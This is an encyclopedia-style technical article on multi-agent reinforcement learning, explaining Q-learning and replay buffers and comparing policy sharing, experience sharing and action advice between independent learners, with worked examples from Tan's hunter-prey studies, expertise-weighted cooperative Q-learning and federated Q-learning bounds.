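# Experience Sharing Between Independently Learning Reinforcement Learning Agents, Compared with Policy Sharing and Action Advice

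## Agents that learn separately by trial and error

Experience sharing is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. When several agents learn at once, one can send records of its attempts to another, so that the other can learn from them too. Agents can also share the behaviour they have learned, or advise each other on what to do next. All of these exchanges build on methods that researchers first developed for agents learning alone.

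### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the environment and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. In chess, a state is a position, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next.

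Each step of this process produces a record $(s, a, r, s')$ of the state, action, reward and next state, called a transition or an experience. An episode is one run of the task from start to end. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, either a fixed choice or a set of probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$.

The agent's objective is the total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

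$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is discounted to about 0.35, so the shorter of two routes to the same goal has the higher return.

### Q-learning

Most of the experiments on sharing use some form of Q-learning. The agent keeps a number $Q(s, a)$ for each pair of state and action, which estimates the discounted return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are right, the best policy follows at once: in each state, take the action with the highest Q-value. After every transition the agent corrects one entry in its table. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule, which comes to three small steps:

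$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \delta = y - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $y$ is the value implied by the new transition, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The gap $\delta$ between $y$ and the old estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the gap that each update closes.

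Suppose the current estimate is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the transition implies a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the TD error is 3.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves from 2 to 2.35.

The agent must also try actions that look inferior, since its estimates may be wrong. A common method, $\epsilon$-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action the agent estimates to be best. Q-learning provably converges to the correct values for a single agent that observes the full state, explores adequately and lowers its learning rate appropriately over time.

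Convergence can be slow when rewards are rare. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, built an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk to show why. The agent starts at one end of a row of $n$ states. In each state, one of two actions moves it a step along the row, and the other ends the episode without a reward. The only reward, a 1, is at the far end, and knowing the right action in one state doesn't help predict the right action in the next. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability $2^{-n}$, or once in 1,024 episodes on average when there are ten states.

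Even a success changes little at first. Suppose every Q-value starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a reward of 1 at the end of a ten-step path. On the first successful run, every transition except the last has a TD error of zero, because it brings no reward and leads to a state whose Q-values are still zero. The last transition raises one Q-value to 0.5. On the second success, the Q-value one step earlier rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Each success extends the updates back by one state, so an agent that uses each transition once and then discards it needs ten successes before the first state's estimate changes.

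### Replay buffers and deep Q-networks

The remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the agent repeatedly samples for its updates, so that one lucky episode can contribute to many updates. The idea dates from the early 1990s and became standard once researchers combined it with neural networks.

A table of Q-values is useless for a task such as a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees the same screen twice. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Their network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one Q-value for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the square of the TD error. In the version that is now usual, the loss for a transition is

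$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s', a') - Q_\theta(s, a) \right)^2$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the agent refreshes only from time to time so that the target does not shift with every update. The 2013 system learned seven Atari games from pixels and score alone. It did better than all earlier methods on six of them and better than an expert human player on three.

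Its buffer held the most recent million frames, and each update used 32 transitions drawn at random. Besides allowing data to be reused, random draws break up the correlation between consecutive screens, which otherwise makes the updates noisy. The buffer also mixes data from many past versions of the policy. Without it, as Mnih and colleagues point out, a network whose best action is currently "left" trains mostly on the left-hand side of the screen, and this feedback loop can drive the weights to a poor solution or make them diverge.

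Uniform draws waste effort, though. In the ten-state Cliffwalk an average random episode lasts about two steps, so the 1,024 episodes that it takes to find the reward leave roughly 2,000 transitions in the buffer, of which one carries a reward. Schaul and colleagues proposed prioritised replay, in which the agent draws a transition more often when its TD error was large the last time the agent used it. The size of the TD error serves as a measure of surprise, and so as a rough proxy for how much the agent can still learn from that transition. They set the probability of drawing transition $i$ to

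$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\omega}}{\sum_k p_k^{\omega}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \varepsilon$$

where $\delta_i$ is the stored TD error, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every transition in play, and the exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of the preference (zero gives uniform draws). Take two transitions with priorities 1 and 0.1. At $\omega = 0.6$, the value that worked best for this variant, the agent draws the more surprising one about 80% of the time. New transitions enter at the highest priority, so that the agent uses each at least once.

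Always replaying the transition with the largest error, with no randomness, works badly. Stored errors go out of date because the agent updates them only when it replays those transitions, and noise in the rewards can also produce large errors. Drawing some transitions more often than they occurred biases the estimates, so the method scales down their updates. On Atari, a DQN with prioritised replay beat one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

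### On-policy and off-policy learning

A replay buffer contains transitions from earlier versions of the agent's policy. Q-learning can use them because it is off-policy, meaning it learns about one policy from data collected by another. Its update needs only the transition $(s, a, r, s')$, regardless of which policy produced it, because the target uses the maximum value over the next actions rather than the value of the action the agent took next.

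On-policy methods lack this freedom. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, adjusts the parameters $\psi$ of a policy directly, by

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \gamma^t G \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $G$ is the agent's return from that step to the end of the episode. The update raises the probability of actions followed by high returns. But $G$ measures the current policy's performance only if that policy produced the whole episode. If an old policy or another agent produced it, the update estimates the wrong quantity unless the learner adds a correction.

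An off-policy learner can formally treat another agent's transitions like its own old ones, so it can learn from shared experience. However, Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, and its convergence guarantees apply to the tabular version.

### Independent learners

The simplest way to extend any of these methods to several agents is to have each agent run it separately. An independent learner updates its own policy from its own stream of data and treats any other agents it meets as part of its environment. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, use the term for agents that cannot observe one another's actions and do not communicate. Work on sharing allows communication but keeps the rest of this definition. Each agent still has its own policy and updates it separately, unlike a group that runs on a single common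 network and so amounts to one learner.

Independent learners store far fewer Q-values than a learner that tracks every combination of the agents' actions. With seven agents and six actions each, they store 42 Q-values per state in total, compared with $6^7$, or 279,936.

Papers on sharing study independent learners in two different situations, and often describe both as "multi-agent". In the first, called concurrent reinforcement learning, every agent has its own copy of the task, and nothing an agent does affects the others. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, write of agents in "a common environment". Their agents share one set of unknown rules, but each moves through its own sequence of states. One of their examples is a web service that assigns an agent to each user. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement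 Learning Agents*, by Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), each agent balances its own pole on its own cart and interacts with the others only to exchange transitions. The copies need not be exact, and in *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the agents' tasks follow the same general equations with different, unknown parameters.

In the other situation, the agents share one environment, modelled as a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents: $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N, s')$. Learning is harder here because each agent changes the others' task as it learns. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. While agent A always plays rock, agent B does best to play paper, and B's estimate for paper climbs towards 1. When A learns to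 play scissors instead, paper earns B −1 in the same state, so the environment has changed from B's perspective even though the rules of the game are the same.

This problem, called non-stationarity, violates an assumption of the convergence proof for Q-learning. Exploration makes it worse. If each of $n$ agents takes a random action 10% of the time, a formula from Matignon and colleagues gives the chance that at least one does so at a given step as $1 - 0.9^n$. That is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. An agent that adapts to a partner's random move as if it were a change of policy can disrupt the partner's learning in turn. Independent Q-learning often performs well despite this, but the conditions that would guarantee its convergence are still an open question.

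The replay buffer also goes out of date, because B's old transitions record wins for paper against a policy its opponent no longer plays. Amato recounts that early work on deep independent learners turned replay off because the agents did worse with it. He attributes the instability to agents drawing different samples and so learning from different moments of their joint history. One fix is for the agents to index their buffers by episode and time step and sample with the same random seed, so that they all replay the same moments. The problem does not arise in parallel copies, because the rules stay fixed and old transitions remain accurate.

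Some well-known experiments fall between the two settings. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid. His main test of sharing used two hunters and one prey. Either hunter could catch the prey alone, and both could occupy the same cell, so neither blocked the other, but a capture by one ended the trial for both. These hunters interacted much less than partners who must act together, so a gain from sharing in such a task is weak evidence about tasks that require coordination.

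### Finding the same reward many times

Separate learners on the same task repeat one another's work. If eight agents act at random in their own copies of the ten-state Cliffwalk until they find the reward, each needs 1,024 episodes on average, or about 8,200 for the group. On average, the first of the eight finds the reward after about 128 episodes and the last after about 2,800. For most of that time, at least one agent has already stored the transition that reaches the reward, but the others cannot read its buffer. Souza and colleagues similarly point out that trial and error in general depends on an agent's luck in reaching the goal for the first time.

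The waste is smaller when rewards are frequent, because every agent gets useful feedback from its first attempts. It is also smaller when agents happen to explore different regions, but then each has learned something the others have not. Tan observed that two hunters learning the same task can have different policies midway through training because they have explored different regions, and that each could complement the other.

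Agents that share data can still duplicate each other's exploration. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy describe a task with many parallel chains, each ending in a reward of unknown size, in which an agent cannot switch chains after entering one. Their agents pool all their data immediately. If every agent follows the same deterministic rule of exploring the most uncertain chain, they all go down the same one and leave the rest unexplored. To explore different chains, the agents must also differ in their behaviour.

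Sending everything also takes a lot of communication, and a receiver may have no use for much of it. An agent that has just found the reward could send its policy, send the transitions that led to the reward, or recommend an action when another agent reaches the same spot. Which of these should agents share?

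## Three things one learner can pass to another

Policy sharing, experience sharing and action advice differ in what one learner sends and in when and how the other uses it.

In policy sharing, the sender transmits what it has learned, which may be its table of Q-values, the weights of its network or the policy itself. The message covers every state for which the sender has an estimate, including states the receiver has never visited. The receiver either replaces its own estimates or blends the two sets, usually at intervals during training. For two agents with tables of Q-values, the blend is

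$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-w)\,Q_i(s,a) + w\,Q_j(s,a)$$

where $i$ is the receiver, $j$ is the sender and $w$ is the weight given to the sender. At $w = 1$ the receiver copies the sender, and at $w = 0.5$ it averages the two tables. The message is a conclusion without its evidence. A Q-value of 0.8 looks the same whether it comes from one lucky episode or from a thousand, so a receiver that averages blindly can spoil a good estimate of its own.

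In experience sharing, the sender sends transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, singly or as whole episodes. The receiver applies its own learning rule to them as if it had collected them itself, either immediately or later from a replay buffer. A Q-learner computes the TD error of a received transition using only its own Q-values, so two receivers with different estimates will make different updates from the same transition.

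In action advice, the sender tells the receiver which action to take in the receiver's current state, typically the action the sender rates highest there, $\arg\max_a Q_j(s,a)$. The receiver takes that action immediately and learns from the result with its ordinary update. Each message gives the sender's conclusion about a single state and is useful only if it arrives before the receiver leaves that state. The sender must also know the receiver's state, either because the receiver reports it or because the sender observes it.

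| | Message | When the receiver uses it | What the receiver does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sharing | Q-values, network weights or a policy, covering many states | At intervals during training | Replaces its estimates or blends them with the sender's |
| Experience sharing | Transitions | Immediately or later, once or repeatedly | Updates its own estimates with its own learning rule |
| Action advice | One action for the receiver's present state | At once | Takes the action, then learns from the result |

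Suppose an agent stands two steps to the left of a goal worth 1, with no other rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$. The sender has learned the correct values for moving right, 0.9 in the first state and 1 in the second. The receiver's Q-values are all zero, and its learning rate is 0.5. If the receiver averages the two tables, its values for moving right become 0.45 and 0.5, and it now heads for the goal from either state.

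If the receiver instead gets the sender's two transitions and replays them in order, the first transition changes nothing, because the values of the next state are still zero. The second raises the value of moving right in the second state to 0.5. The value in the first state rises to 0.225 only when the receiver replays the pair again. If the sender advises "right" twice, the receiver reaches the goal and ends up with the same Q-values as after one replay, but it has taken two steps of its own and collected the reward.

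Sharing the policy was the quickest of the three here because the sender's values were correct. If the sender had wrongly valued moving left at 0.9, averaging would have passed on half of that error. Sharing transitions would have passed on none of it, since they record only what happened.

### Tan's hunters

Tan's study of hunters and prey was an early attempt to compare such messages on one task. He asked whether learners that communicate would outperform the same number of learners that do not, and wrote that nobody had yet made that comparison.

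Sen and Weiss, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, describe the grid as 10 by 10 cells. At each step every agent moved up, down, left or right. A hunter could see only the cells within a certain distance, called its visual-field depth. Its state was the relative position of the nearest visible prey, such as (−2, 2), with one extra state for seeing no prey. At a depth of 2 the hunter sees a block of 5 by 5 cells, so it has at most 26 states and, with four actions, 104 Q-values to learn. A capture brought a reward, and every step without one brought a penalty.

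Each hunter used the one-step Q-learning rule, but it explored in a different way from the $\epsilon$-greedy method. It chose each action with a probability that rose with its Q-value, according to the Boltzmann distribution:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the hunter's choice more random. With two actions whose Q-values are 1 and 0, the hunter picks the better one 62% of the time at $T = 2$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. Tan measured the average number of steps to a capture while the hunters trained this way. Once their performance stabilised, he measured it again with each hunter always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

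He compared sharing policies with sharing episodes using two hunters and one prey, which either hunter could catch alone. In the simplest form of cooperation, both hunters used and updated a single policy. That policy received two updates per step instead of one, and the pair converged much sooner than two independent hunters.

Tan then gave each hunter its own policy and had the two average their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps. All three versions converged sooner than independent learning. The best interval depended on how far the hunters could see. He also suggested a more selective method, untested in the paper, in which a hunter adopts its partner's decision only when it is not confident in its own.

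In the test of experience sharing, a hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the whole episode that led to the capture, as a sequence of sensations, actions and rewards. The partner replayed the episode from start to finish, updating its own policy along the way. Each hunter thus learned from its own experience and its partner's successes, but not from its partner's failures, because the trial ended with the first capture and only the successful hunter sent anything. Sharing episodes also sped up training.

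In the last version, two novices received episodes from an expert, a hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey. They improved much faster than any of the other pairs. Tan points out that the expert could also be another hunter that had already learned the task.

Early in training, all the cooperating pairs outperformed the independent pair, and the pair with an expert outperformed them all, both by statistically significant margins. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of the methods that relied only on peers was better than the others. All the groups, including the independent hunters, eventually reached the same level of performance.

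This result does not show that policies and episodes are equally useful, because with only two hunters and a small table of Q-values, one method has little room to outperform the other. Equal final performance is also expected on a task that a lone hunter can master given enough trials, since sharing can speed up learning but add little to the final result. By contrast, Ellowitz (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Policy Sharing*, simulated a population of agents learning the same task and found that sharing policies both shortened the time to reach stable performance and improved that performance.

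The gain from the expert is good evidence that a learner benefits from a better sender, but not that episodes are the best way to pass on what an expert knows. Tan changed the quality of the data and kept the type of message the same. Novices that could copy the expert's policy, or get its advice at every step, would have hunted like an expert from the first trial.

Tan found practical differences between the messages. He calculated upper limits on the communication each needs and argued that agents must be similar to exchange policies, but that different agents can use each other's episodes if they can interpret them.

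### Advice between learners

Tan divided the messages that agents can exchange into immediate information (such as sensations, actions or rewards), episodes and learned policies. His case studies did not include action advice, which came from work on teachers, some of it from the same period. Nunes and Oliveira describe two examples in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*. Lin (1992) used a human teacher to help Q-learning agents through two mazes. The teaching helped on the harder maze but seemed to make no difference on the easier one. Clouse (1996) had an automated expert give a learner actions to perform, which reduced the time it spent exploring.

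Nunes and Oliveira asked whether agents that were all still learning could advise one another. Each agent controlled the traffic lights at its own simulated crossing and decided how to split the green time between the north-south and east-west lanes. The crossings were not connected, so the agents worked on separate tasks in parallel. They also used different learning methods: hill-climbing, simulated annealing, an evolutionary algorithm and Q-learning. Their internal parameters therefore had no common meaning, and Nunes and Oliveira ruled out exchanging them.

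The agents announced their scores at the end of each stage of training. An agent could then send its current state to a peer with a better score, and the peer would reply with its best known response for that state. First results indicated that this could speed up learning, but also that bad advice, or relying on advice blindly, could disturb it. An adviser that is still learning may have a better overall score and still be wrong about a particular state.

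These agents went beyond the basic definition of action advice by treating the recommended action as the correct answer for that state and adjusting their parameters towards it, which is supervised learning. A learner that merely follows advice learns from the resulting reward, so a bad recommendation wastes a step and the result appears in the learner's own data. Training on the advice instead makes the learner adopt the adviser's conclusion directly, as in policy sharing, but for only one state at a time.

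Nunes and Oliveira describe their method as selectively sharing episodes by requesting advice. It is advice in the terms used here, because the message contains an action for a given state but no reward or next state.

### How surveys classify the messages

Two later surveys divide the field differently. Da Silva and Costa's (2019) *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* first classifies transfer by where the knowledge comes from. In intra-agent transfer, an agent reuses what it learned in earlier tasks. In inter-agent transfer, the knowledge comes from another agent. In one of the survey's examples, moving all of a robot's data into a second robot with a similar body counts as intra-agent transfer, but it counts as inter-agent transfer if the second robot is an agent in its own right and tries to merge the data with its own experience.

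They then list thirteen kinds of knowledge that an agent can transfer, including action advice and experiences. They warn that a receiver may have to adapt another agent's samples to its own sensors or task. Policy sharing as defined above covers three of their categories: value functions, policies and function approximators, which are the networks or formulas used in place of a table. The other eight include rules, models of the task, and curricula that divide a hard task into easier ones.

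Their survey also defines terms for the agents involved. An advisor usually observes an advisee's state and makes a suggestion for the current situation, without needing to know how the advisee learns. A teacher may know more about its student's algorithm or representation, so it can also send value estimates, models or demonstrations that cover any part of the task. An observer learns by watching a mentor, which sends nothing. None of these terms fits two novices that exchange transitions, because each implies that one agent knows more than the other.

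*Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) covers only what it calls instruction, which is information that a teacher sends to speed up a learner's progress. The information must be specific to the task, the learner must be able to interpret it, and it must arrive during training. The teacher must also devise it without detailed knowledge of the learner's internal representations. This last condition excludes copying a model from one robot to another and models that several agents share and update directly. Most policy sharing therefore falls outside this survey, though it counts as transfer in the 2019 survey.

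Action advice is the central case for Da Silva and colleagues, who report that it is the most common form of instruction between automated agents. Agents that agree on what the actions mean can name one, which is easier than translating one agent's internal model into another's. Transitions from another agent can also meet all four conditions, since the sender doesn't need to know how the receiver learns. But they also assume that the teacher is competent at the task, even if it isn't better than the learner at every moment. Tan's two hunters began by moving at random, so neither would have qualified as a teacher at the start, yet the episodes they exchanged helped them both. A survey of teaching is therefore likely to leave out some of the benefit that equally inexperienced agents can get from one another.

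### Borderline cases

Some large training systems, such as Ape-X and IMPALA, train a single agent on data collected by many copies of it. Each copy, called an actor, plays the task and sends its transitions to a central learner, which updates a network and sends the new weights back. Although transitions go one way and a policy goes the other, this is neither experience sharing nor policy sharing, because the actors do not learn. If the connection fails, an actor continues with its last policy and stops improving, whereas an independent learner keeps improving from its own data.

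Tan's two hunters with a single policy belong in the same category. He assumes that one hunter keeps the policy, while the other sends its current sensation, receives an action, and returns the reward. This differs from action advice because the hunter receiving the action has no policy of its own to improve. Using one policy or network for all agents is usually called parameter sharing.

Experience sharing can have the same effect. Nunes and Oliveira note that agents that share every episode become almost a single learning system and produce little new knowledge, since they may all follow the same path through the possible solutions. They still meet the definition of independent learners because each updates its own policy, but their data has lost much of the variety that made it worth exchanging.

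Recorded expert demonstrations count as experience if they include rewards and resemble advice if they don't. Tan's expert episodes included rewards, so the novices could apply Q-learning to them as they would to a peer's episodes. That makes them experience sharing, even though the expert was not learning. Without rewards, a recording contains only states and the expert's actions. A Q-learner cannot compute a TD error from these, but it can learn to imitate the actions. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that demonstration could be seen as "dense action advice". The content is similar, but advice is given for the learner's current state, and a recording covers only the states the expert visited, which may not include that one.

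A learner can also benefit from an expert that sends no messages. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), an observer watched an expert mentor cross a 10-by-10 grid from the upper-left corner to a goal in the lower-right. Moves went in the intended direction 90% of the time. The observer built a model of the task from what it saw and improved faster than an agent exploring alone. This resembles experience sharing, except that the observer has to gather the experience with its own sensors.

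An agent may instead ask a peer for a single Q-value, or for the Q-values of one state. The message is as small and specific as advice, but it contains a learned estimate. If the receiver stores that estimate, this is policy sharing on a very small scale. For example, a receiver that rates an action at 0.2 might average this with its peer's 0.8 and store 0.5, changing its estimate without taking the action. If the receiver uses the Q-values only to choose its next action, it has received advice and also knows how strongly the peer prefers one action to another.

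Learners that use neural networks can also share gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a learner's data would move its weights. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system by Wu and Zeng (2023) in which agents shared gradients while learning CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. This made training more stable and easier to scale, but every agent had to use the same learning algorithm in the same environment. In the 2025 work, agents share their policy and value models instead, so agents with different algorithms can take part. Gradient sharing is closest to policy sharing, because the sender has already turned its transitions into a weight change and the receiver cannot reinterpret them.

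Observations sent while agents are acting fall outside all three definitions. Tan also tested these by adding a scout that moved at random and could not catch prey. At every step, the scout told the hunter what it saw and how it had moved. If the scout is at (3, 1) relative to the hunter and sees prey at (−1, 2) relative to itself, the prey is at (2, 3) relative to the hunter. The hunter used the scout's report only when it saw no prey of its own. Hunters with a scout generally caught the prey in fewer steps, and the advantage grew as the scout could see farther.

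The message describes the hunter's current state, but not what to do there or what happened when another agent tried. The benefit also depends on the connection staying open. If communication stops, a hunter that relies on a scout loses some of its observations, while a hunter that has learned from a partner's episodes keeps what it learned.

When two hunters shared their observations with each other, the results depended on how far they could see. At the shortest range, sharing made training slower than independent learning and left final performance unchanged. A short-sighted hunter could not stay near the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. At the middle range, sharing improved only final performance, and at the longest range it improved both training and final performance.

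Tan also had hunters share observations in tasks where two of them had to close in on the same prey. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones and failed. Hunters that could see each other learned more slowly at first, because their states now had to include the partner's position, but they soon overtook the independent pair. Hunters that also exchanged observations learned even more slowly at first but performed best in the end. Tan did not test sharing policies or episodes on these tasks.

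## Sharing learned policies

The simplest way to share a policy is to copy it, setting $Q_i \leftarrow Q_j$, or $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_j$ for neural networks. This makes sense if the sender is better in every state. Otherwise the receiver loses whatever it knew that the sender did not. If two hunters have explored opposite halves of a grid, the one that copies the other gains knowledge of one half but loses its knowledge of the other.

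Averaging keeps something from everybody. In a group of $N$ agents, each one sets

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Q_j(s,a)$$

Agents can merge tables entry by entry because the entry for a given state and action means the same thing in every table. If the $N$ estimates have independent errors of similar size, averaging them reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$.

An entry that an agent has never updated is only a starting value, though, not an estimate. Suppose one of three agents has learned that two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.3, while the other two tables still hold zeros. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1. The better action still ranks first, but under the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 0.4, the first agent now picks it 62% of the time instead of 82%. The other two agents also pick it 62% of the time, up from 50%.

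### Weighting senders by expertise

*Cooperative Q-learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpour and Nakano, 2001) objected that plain averaging gives a novice's values as much weight as an expert's. Averaging also leaves every agent with the same table, so the group adapts less well when the environment changes. The 2000 conference version, *Expertness Measuring in Cooperative Learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpur and colleagues), noted that averaging requires a lot of communication, because every agent must send every cell of its table.

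In their alternative, each agent $j$ has an expertise score $e_j$, and a learner borrows only from agents that score higher than itself:

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_i)\,Q_i + \lambda_i \sum_{j:\,e_j>e_i} \frac{e_j-e_i}{\sum_{k:\,e_k>e_i}(e_k-e_i)}\;Q_j$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ sets how much agent $i$ relies on others. Suppose three agents have scores of 10, 4 and 1, and $\lambda = 0.7$. The weakest agent gives weight 0.525 to the strongest, 0.175 to the middle one and 0.3 to itself. The middle agent gives 0.7 to the strongest and 0.3 to itself. The strongest agent gives 0.3 to itself and nothing to the others, which would multiply its whole table by 0.3. An implementation therefore needs an exception that leaves that agent's table unchanged.

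The harder part is measuring expertise. Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues tried six scores, all simple to compute. Three can only grow with experience: the sum of all rewards, the sum of all penalties (as a positive number), and the two added together. Penalties count because an agent that has failed often at least knows what to avoid. The other scores were the net sum of rewards and penalties, the change in that sum since the last exchange, and the inverse of the number of moves the agent needs to reach the goal.

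They tested these on three hunters, each learning alone with its own prey, which either moved at random or fled from the hunter. The hunters split 1,000 trials either equally or 6:3:1, and merged their tables after every 50. The table gives the percentage improvement over independent learning in the average number of moves to a capture.

| How Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues merged the tables | Equal experience, random prey | Equal experience, fleeing prey | Unequal experience, random prey | Unequal experience, fleeing prey |
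|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0 | −3.1 | −2.7 | −7.6 |
| Weighted by rewards | 0.4 | −2.0 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| Weighted by penalties | 0.2 | −0.2 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| Weighted by rewards plus penalties | −0.1 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Weighted by net reward | −1.4 | −3.3 | −15.3 | −51.2 |
| Weighted by change in reward | 0.7 | −1.3 | −7.5 | −47.5 |
| Weighted by speed | 2.1 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −0.7 |

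Sharing made almost no difference when the hunters had equal experience. When their experience was unequal, the three scores that can only increase improved performance by 8–14%, plain averaging reduced it, and two other scores reduced it severely. The net sum failed because a hunter receives a penalty on every step without a capture, so the hunter with the most trials had accumulated the most penalties and the novices were rated as more expert.

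The three successful scores mostly reflect how long an agent has been learning. The hunter with the most practice was presumably also the best, so this experiment cannot show whether the scores would identify the most skilled of several equally practised agents.

The gain was larger in a second task, in which pairs of simulated robots learned to push an object to a target. Each pair had one table, and three pairs with unequal practice shared their tables after every 100 trials. After up to 50,000 trials, independent pairs needed 25–28 moves, depending on the size of the penalty, and plain averaging saved at most one move. Every form of expertise weighting tested on this task reduced the number to 20.5–22.5, including the net sum, which had done badly in the hunt.

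In *A comparison study of cooperative Q-learning algorithms for independent learners*, Abed-Alguni, Paul and colleagues compared four ways of sharing Q-values, including the expertise weighting above, and a fifth algorithm that aggregated their results. They tested the algorithms on several shortest-path problems and the taxi problem, in which an agent picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Here too, sharing brought no benefit over Q-learning alone when the learners were equally experienced. When their experience differed, most of the algorithms beat Q-learning alone by similar amounts, especially when the agents shared often.

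The learning rate is probably part of the reason that equally experienced agents gain nothing from averaging their Q-values, even though together they have seen more than any one of them. Suppose an action always brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that $\alpha = 0.1$. After trying the action ten times, an agent that started from zero has a Q-value of $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. The average across three such agents is also 0.65, whereas a single agent that learned from all thirty transitions would have $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't move the estimate further towards the correct value than each agent's own updates did.

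Equally experienced agents can still benefit from sharing policies if they have visited different states. This may be why Tan's hunters learned faster when they averaged their policies.

### When N agents learn N times as fast

Theorists studying federated reinforcement learning have worked out when averaging does help equally experienced agents. In this setting, agents learn locally and a server combines what they have learned without seeing their raw data. The usual reasons for withholding the data are privacy and bandwidth.

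Woo, Joshi and Chi (2025), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analysed the basic algorithm. Each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own copy of the task, and after every $\tau$ updates all the agents replace their tables with the average of the $N$ tables. In the simplest version each agent has a simulator, so it can sample a next state for every state-action pair at every step. To bring every Q-value within $\Delta$ of its true value, each agent then needs a number of samples of the order of

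$$\frac{|S||A|}{N(1-\gamma)^5\Delta^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The $N$ in the denominator is the N-fold speed-up: with ten times as many agents, each needs a tenth of the data.

The proof relies on a learning rate proportional to $N$. In the example above, three agents with $\alpha = 0.3$ instead of 0.1 would reach 0.97 after ten visits each. Such a high learning rate makes a lone agent's estimates noisy, but averaging removes much of the noise. The hunters of Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues kept their learning rate at 0.01 whether they shared or not, so they could not benefit from this speedup.

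The federated guarantee is better than the best single-agent bound only when $N$ exceeds roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, because it has $(1-\gamma)^5$ where the single-agent bound has $(1-\gamma)^4$. That means about 10 agents at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning* (Salgia and Chi, 2024) removed this limitation with an algorithm that needs only $|S||A|/(N(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples per agent, which is the best possible.

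The agents can't learn separately and average their Q-values only once at the end, partly because the Q-learning update takes the maximum of noisy estimates, which is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. If a thousand agents each take the maximum and then average the results, they still get about 0.5, because they are all biased in the same direction. If they average their estimates of each action first, both averages are near 0, and so is their maximum.

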